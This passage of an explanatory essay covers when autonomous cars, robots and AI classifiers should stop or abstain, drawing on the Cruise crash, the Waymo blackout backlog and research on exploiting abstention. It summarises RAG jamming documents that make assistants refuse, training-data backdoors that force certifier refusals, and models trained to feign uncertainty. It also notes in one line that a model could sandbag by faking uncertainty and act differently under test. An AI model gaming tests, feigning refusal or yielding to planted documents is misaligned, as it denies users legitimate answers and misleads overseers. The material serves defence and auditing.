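Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found no fault in the car's hardware or software that contributed to the crash. After a collision, the car could make an emergency stop and stay there, or move to the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. The system had lost track of exactly where the woman was and misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

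A second error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The software was also mistaken about where the woman was. It failed to recognise her as a pedestrian too, but that did not affect the choice, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person.

Pulling over is often right, because a car that stays in its lane after a light sideswipe may cause another crash. But pulling over is terrible if someone is under the car, and the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on one uncertain judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then wait for a minute whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 10,000. The chance was far higher in this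 case, because the car had just hit an object that its software classed as a possible person.

Waiting would also have brought useful information. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it knows where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and investigated before driving on.

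Another automatic stop ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the system stopped the car in response to the mismatch, still without recognising that anyone was there. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The system had injured her further by acting on a definite but mistaken diagnosis, and it then prevented more injury by stopping in response to something it could not explain.

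Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said its software could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in large part because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move among people have a related problem. To cross a busy station hall, a robot predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids them all. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might reach. In a dense crowd, these areas cover every route, so the robot finds no path that is safe enough and either stands still or makes pointless evasive movements. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

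A fixed limit on risk is enough to make a robot stop in a crowd. Suppose a robot takes a path only if the chance of bumping into anyone is below 1%, and each person near the path adds 0.1%. With five people nearby, the total is about 0.5% and the robot goes. With 20 people, it is about 2% on every path and the robot stops. Waiting does not help while the hall stays crowded, because the robot learns nothing that would bring the risk below its limit.

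Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movements better would not solve the problem, because a tightly packed crowd may leave no gap even if the robot knows everyone's intended path. People get through crowds because others make room for them. A robot therefore has to model how people will respond to its movements, and recognize that moving forward slowly may open a path. This is also dangerous, because people will sometimes not step aside when the robot expects them to.

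A small delivery robot that freezes in a hall does little harm, but a car that freezes halfway across a junction could cause a crash. The car's planner, like the guardrail that rejects every action, has to estimate the harm from stopping.

### Many cars waiting at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some cars added to the congestion.

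Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The first few hours went well. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

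To see how quickly such a backlog can grow, suppose a company has 800 cars and enough remote workers to clear 60 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car has a 5% chance of needing help in any hour, so the company receives an average of 40 requests an hour. If the cars need help independently of one another, it will receive more than 60 in only about one hour in a thousand.

Now a power cut raises each car's chance of sending a request to 25%. The company receives 200 requests an hour and falls behind by 140 every hour. After one hour, a car that joins the back of the queue will wait 2 hours and 20 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 4 hours and 40 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall to 40 an hour, the workers reduce the backlog of 280 by only 20 an hour and need another 14 hours to clear it. In practice, the company would send staff to move the cars or tell the cars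 to drive on.

The average refusal rate does not measure this risk. Eight hundred human drivers would each make their own judgement at a dark signal, but 800 copies of one system tend to become unsure for the same reason at the same time. The harm of the fallback, f in the test for total harm, also rises with the number of refusals. One car that waits 20 seconds for an answer does almost no harm, so a rule may pass the test when its developers try it on a single car but fail when hundreds of cars follow it together.

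Stopped cars can make matters worse by blocking each other. Smith points out that this happened with some of the robotaxis, so workers might have to free particular cars first. A company that answers requests in the order they arrive could spend time on a car that is still blocked in. Smith suspects that poor management of these requests is a problem across the industry.

People outside the cars bore much of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which submits evidence on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes three cases that affected the fire department. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation where the power cut began had to spend time moving a third. Waymo cars also blocked public transit in at least seven incidents,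 one lasting 41 minutes.

The company's hotline for emergency services was supposed to limit the harm when a car stopped in the wrong place, but the event that stopped the cars also overwhelmed the hotline. City dispatchers called it 31 times in about five hours and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), said this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, which would call for a different remedy. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company had since expanded, but the rule and the capacity behind it had not kept up.

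Waymo's fix is to make its cars request remote checks less often. Its staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information when they reach a dark signal. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes should prevent the same backlog, but whether they make the cars safer depends on how many mistakes the checks were catching. Knowing how often remote workers told a car not to go would settle this, but Waymo's filing does not include that figure.

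### How often stopping works

These events are well known because they went wrong, and most stops do not. During the blackout, an exceptionally bad day, the 829 Waymo cars made 1,593 long stops, or about two per car. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, or about one for every 13 cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

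SFMTA found reports of 42 separate incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo serves tens of thousands of trips a day in California, so if that previous Saturday was typical, reported stops are rare. The city warns that its records miss many incidents because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

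Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the 2023 crash, the first in which one of them injured a pedestrian. That figure reflects everything the cars did, not just how well they stopped. The crash is more direct evidence. The robotaxi braked because it detected an unidentified obstacle that might have been a person, and it later stopped dragging the woman because of an unexplained wheel reading. In both cases, stopping was right even though the system did not know what was happening.

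This evidence doesn't show how many crashes the stops prevented, but it does suggest that a brief stop usually does little harm when the car is moving slowly, few other cars are stopping and help arrives soon. In the blackout, many cars stopped at once and help was slow to arrive.

### What regulators have done since

Regulators have mostly focused on how fast a company can clear a stopped car. California's DMV announced new rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically close areas to the cars during emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue notices for suspected traffic violations. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to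 respond (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*, 2026).

The rules did not end the problem. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Sending cars alerts about power cuts may not help when other events stop many of them at once. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

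California has since passed a law that allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a self-driving car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and that requires companies to provide stronger support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay would probably have qualified for a penalty, but a 25-minute delay would not, even though it could easily be fatal.

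SFMTA has asked companies to address the cause of the backlog more directly by writing emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, testing them with city agencies and updating them as the fleets grow. This would help because a procedure that works for 100 cars can fail for 1,000. Companies would also have to share data on where and how long their cars stop, some of which Waymo treats as confidential.

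Penalties for stopping could encourage companies to keep their cars moving when they should not. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design that made the robotaxi pull over so quickly in 2023. In November 2026, California regulators responded to cars that kept moving when they should have stopped. They banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), because the cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

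## Who can exploit a system that stops when unsure?

The San Francisco blackout that stopped robotaxis was an accident, but people can also deliberately make a cautious system stop, or trick it into carrying on when it should stop. The system's owner may benefit too, by using "the model was unsure" as an excuse for turning someone away. Unlike money pumps, these tactics can work even on a system whose choices are consistent.

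### Stopping a car

In July 2023, shortly before California regulators were due to vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand their robotaxi services in San Francisco, a group called Safe Street Rebel protested by immobilising empty cars with traffic cones. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports the group's complaint that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. LAist's *Armed With Traffic Cones, Protesters Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* reports that the group did this dozens of times, and that each car stayed frozen until someone removed the cone.

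Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion. The regulators approved the expansion in August. The cars were not necessarily wrong to stop, since a human driver would not drive off with a cone on the car either. But a human driver could get out and remove it, while the robotaxi had to wait for someone else to do it.

A man in Denver has trapped Waymo cars with his own car and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since September 2026, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Prosecutors have not charged him because they found no damage, Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. Waymo puts the cost at about $2,000. Because the man blocks the road with his car as well as cones, even a bolder robotaxi would have to stop.

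Stopping can be much worse for a passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a man who spent about ten minutes trapped in an immobilised Waymo in May 2026 while two vandals attacked it and shattered the windshield. He could not get customer service to move the car. A rule that treats a stationary car as safe does not account for this danger.

Some cars may also stop when nothing is in their way. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested three planners from two open-source driving systems. Planners are the programs that determine when a car goes, stops or changes lanes. The study found nine flaws that let harmless-looking objects or vehicles make a planner give up a manoeuvre it could safely have completed. Seven of these flaws could stop a car permanently. In simulation, a car stopped permanently on an empty road because of ordinary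 objects that were off the road.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies make planners very cautious because a single fatal crash can ruin their business. A rival company or a political group could exploit that caution. Remote help may not solve the problem. In one video, a Waymo car stuck near cones called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and the trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have. Wan and colleagues did not test commercial robotaxis for these flaws, but their search method lets developers look for similar ones before release.

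### Hiding an answer

Someone who wants to keep information from the public could try to make an AI assistant decline to give it. Many assistants search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can with customer reviews or web pages, one of them may plant a document that makes the assistant refuse to answer a particular question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries.

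In tests on six small and medium-sized open models, a single planted document stopped the assistant from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model and the test. The assistant usually still had four genuine documents to work from.

Documents made for one model rarely worked on another, blocking at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents made specifically for three commercial models blocked one to three questions out of ten. All these models are now old, so the figures don't show how vulnerable current assistants are.

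Unlike a false answer, a refusal contains nothing that users can check against other sources. Users are also used to assistants saying that they lack information or that a question is unsafe, so they may not suspect interference.

Training a model to be safer may make this problem worse. Of three similar-sized models, the one that scored highest for trustworthiness on a prominent benchmark was the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and other benchmarks showed no clear relationship. But a link is plausible, because a model that readily refuses harmful questions may also be easier to convince that a harmless question is harmful.

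Shafran and colleagues tested several defences:

| Defence | Questions blocked | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording each question | 2% to 16% | The assistant may stop answering some questions it used to answer |
| Rewording every stored document | Under 10% | Expensive, and may make answers worse |
| Using ten documents instead of five | 51% instead of 66% on one model, 26% instead of 39% on another | Long inputs may not fit |
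| SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | 5% to 20%, compared with 25% to 60% without it | The model may also ignore legitimate instructions |

A filter for unnatural text also worked well because the planted documents read very differently from genuine ones, but attackers might learn to write more naturally. Another training method, StruQ, protected two of the three models against planted instructions but made them more vulnerable to planted documents that contained no instructions. Developers therefore need to test whether a defence prevents provoked refusals, even if it works against other attacks.

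### Overloading the fallback

An attacker can also target whoever handles the refused cases. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies classifiers that abstain unless a program called a certifier can prove that no small change to the input would alter the classifier's answer. Attackers can use the certifier to cause refusals, even though it is meant to stop them from causing wrong answers.

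Lorenz and colleagues tampered with the training of classifiers so that the certifier would fail on inputs containing a mark the attacker chose. In one test on handwritten digits, adding 1% poisoned examples to the training data cut the share of marked images that the certifier could approve from 88% to 16%. In another test, where the attacker controlled the whole training process, the share fell from 95% to zero. The classifiers behaved almost normally on unmarked images, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

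In the second test, the classifier still labeled 98.6% of the marked images correctly, although the system refused them all. Under the test for total harm, the refusals would reduce errors only if human reviewers were wrong on fewer than 1.4% of these images. But the operator couldn't just ignore the certifier, because that would remove the protection against altered inputs.

The average cost of handling a case is

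cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback,

where a is the share of cases on which the model abstains. Suppose an app store checks each new app for malware at a cost of 1 cent, and sends uncertain cases to a person at a cost of $10. If 2% of apps need a person, the average cost is 21 cents. If an attacker raises this to 90%, it is $9.01. The store probably doesn't have enough reviewers, so legitimate apps and security updates would have to wait.

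Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against tampering. Two failed to detect it. The third removed inactive parts of the network, which raised the share of marked images that the certifier could approve from 16% to 38%, still far below the 91% for unmarked images. They conclude that a fallback must have the capacity to handle every case, not just the few it usually receives. This is safe but expensive, since most of that capacity would normally be idle. They also suggest looking for ways to guarantee a limit on how often an attacker can make a system abstain.

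### Making a system confident when it is wrong

Other attackers want the system to keep going. Someone who submits a forged document, for example, benefits if an automated check accepts it with high confidence and never passes it to a person. This kind of attack doesn't cause a sudden rise in refusals that operators might notice.

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered images as well as ordinary ones. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether this also helps a classifier detect its remaining errors.

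In tests of six existing methods on small photographs, several made classifiers more accurate under attack but worse at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones. In one comparison of three strong methods, classifiers could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the risk of error to 5%. An ideal confidence score would have let them answer more than half.

Developers usually judge a classifier's defences by its accuracy under attack. The classifier can improve on that measure while making more confident mistakes, which an abstention rule will not catch.

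Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that protects both a network's answer and its confidence in that answer. Their network outputs a distribution over probabilities. They train it on images altered to distort that distribution as much as possible, so that it learns to keep the distribution stable.

Accuracy averaged over ordinary and attacked images rose to 71.8%, from 70.3% for the best existing method. A measure of how often errors get past abstention, averaged over all levels of coverage, fell from 7.7 to 6.5.

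The improvement is useful but modest. The new method still misclassified about 44% of attacked images when it could not abstain, and in some tests an existing method was slightly more accurate under attack. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The new classifiers got about 88% of those right, compared with about 93.5% on the same dataset for the classifier that Geifman and El-Yaniv trained without adversarial training. Sournac and colleagues have not yet tested their method on larger images or other kinds of data.

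### Owners who want to turn people away

An organisation that runs an abstaining system may want it to refuse certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could draw regulators' attention, so the lender makes its model look uncertain about them. It then sends them through a slow review or demands more paperwork until many give up.

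Rabanser and colleagues trained models to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the same quality of answers, so checking a model's accuracy would not expose the manipulation. The table shows three of their tests. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
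|---|---|---|---|
| Predict loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 |
| Predict high income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 |
| Estimate age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 |

The defence looks for people about whom the model is less confident than it should be. An auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known answers, groups the results by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. If the model is about 60% confident in its predictions for 100 applicants but gets about 94 of them right, it is underconfident about those applicants.

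Checking each band matters because a small group has little effect on the average. The targeted group in the loan test made up only 2% of the data. The overall calibration error was 2.9 points, but the error in the band where the lender had placed the group was 11 points.

A dishonest lender could still invent scores for the audit or use a different model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore require the lender to commit to one model and provide a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The auditor can verify that the committed model produced the scores and that no band's error exceeds a set limit, but learns nothing else about the model. This protects real applicants only if the lender uses the same model for them.

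The proof took about 0.4 seconds per person for the loan model, so an audit of 1,000 people would take about seven minutes. For the age model, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs. Audits of large models would have to be smaller or use more computers.

The audit also depends on having enough people from the targeted group in the reference data. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of that group, the manipulation became much harder to detect. In the loan test, a random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 20 from the group, and an auditor may not know which group to look for. The lender could supply the data more cheaply, but then the auditor would have to trust the lender not to leave the group out.

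Failing the audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate. Ordering the lender to recalibrate the model might not help the applicants. As Rabanser notes, standard recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same people could still be refused first.

Passing a calibration test doesn't prove that a lender is fair. A lender could collect so little information about a group that its model really was uncertain about them. The model would be calibrated, but the lender would still be responsible for the refusals. An auditor could look for this by comparing refusal rates between groups and asking what happened to the people the model refused.

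A model could also fake uncertainty to avoid a task, and an audit might miss this if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

### Setting the threshold

A more sensitive trigger catches more errors but is easier for an attacker to set off. Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases. It assigns 65% confidence to 40 answers, 75% to 100, 85% to 200 and 95% to 660. An attacker can raise or lower the confidence of any answer by ten percentage points without changing the answer.

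| | Refuse below 70% | Refuse below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases refused without an attack | 40 | 340 |
| Errors among those cases | 14 | 69 |
| Further cases an attacker can halt | 100 | 660 |
| Errors answered if an attacker raises confidence | 102 | 63 |

With the higher threshold, the system catches 69 of its 102 errors instead of 14, and lets fewer errors through even when an attacker raises its confidence. But an attacker who lowers its confidence can halt all 1,000 cases instead of 140. The higher threshold is therefore better where wrong answers are the main danger and the fallback has plenty of capacity, though the lower one may be better where delay is dangerous and few people are available to help.

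Developers can improve this trade-off by making confidence harder to manipulate. If the attacker could move the system's confidence by only four points, neither attack would work at either threshold in this example. Sournac and colleagues' training has a similar aim, but it makes manipulation harder, not impossible.

Operators might also be tempted to lower the confidence threshold for answering whenever the fallback is overloaded. This would clear the queue, but an attacker could then flood the system with uncertain cases to make it answer a dangerous one it would normally refuse.
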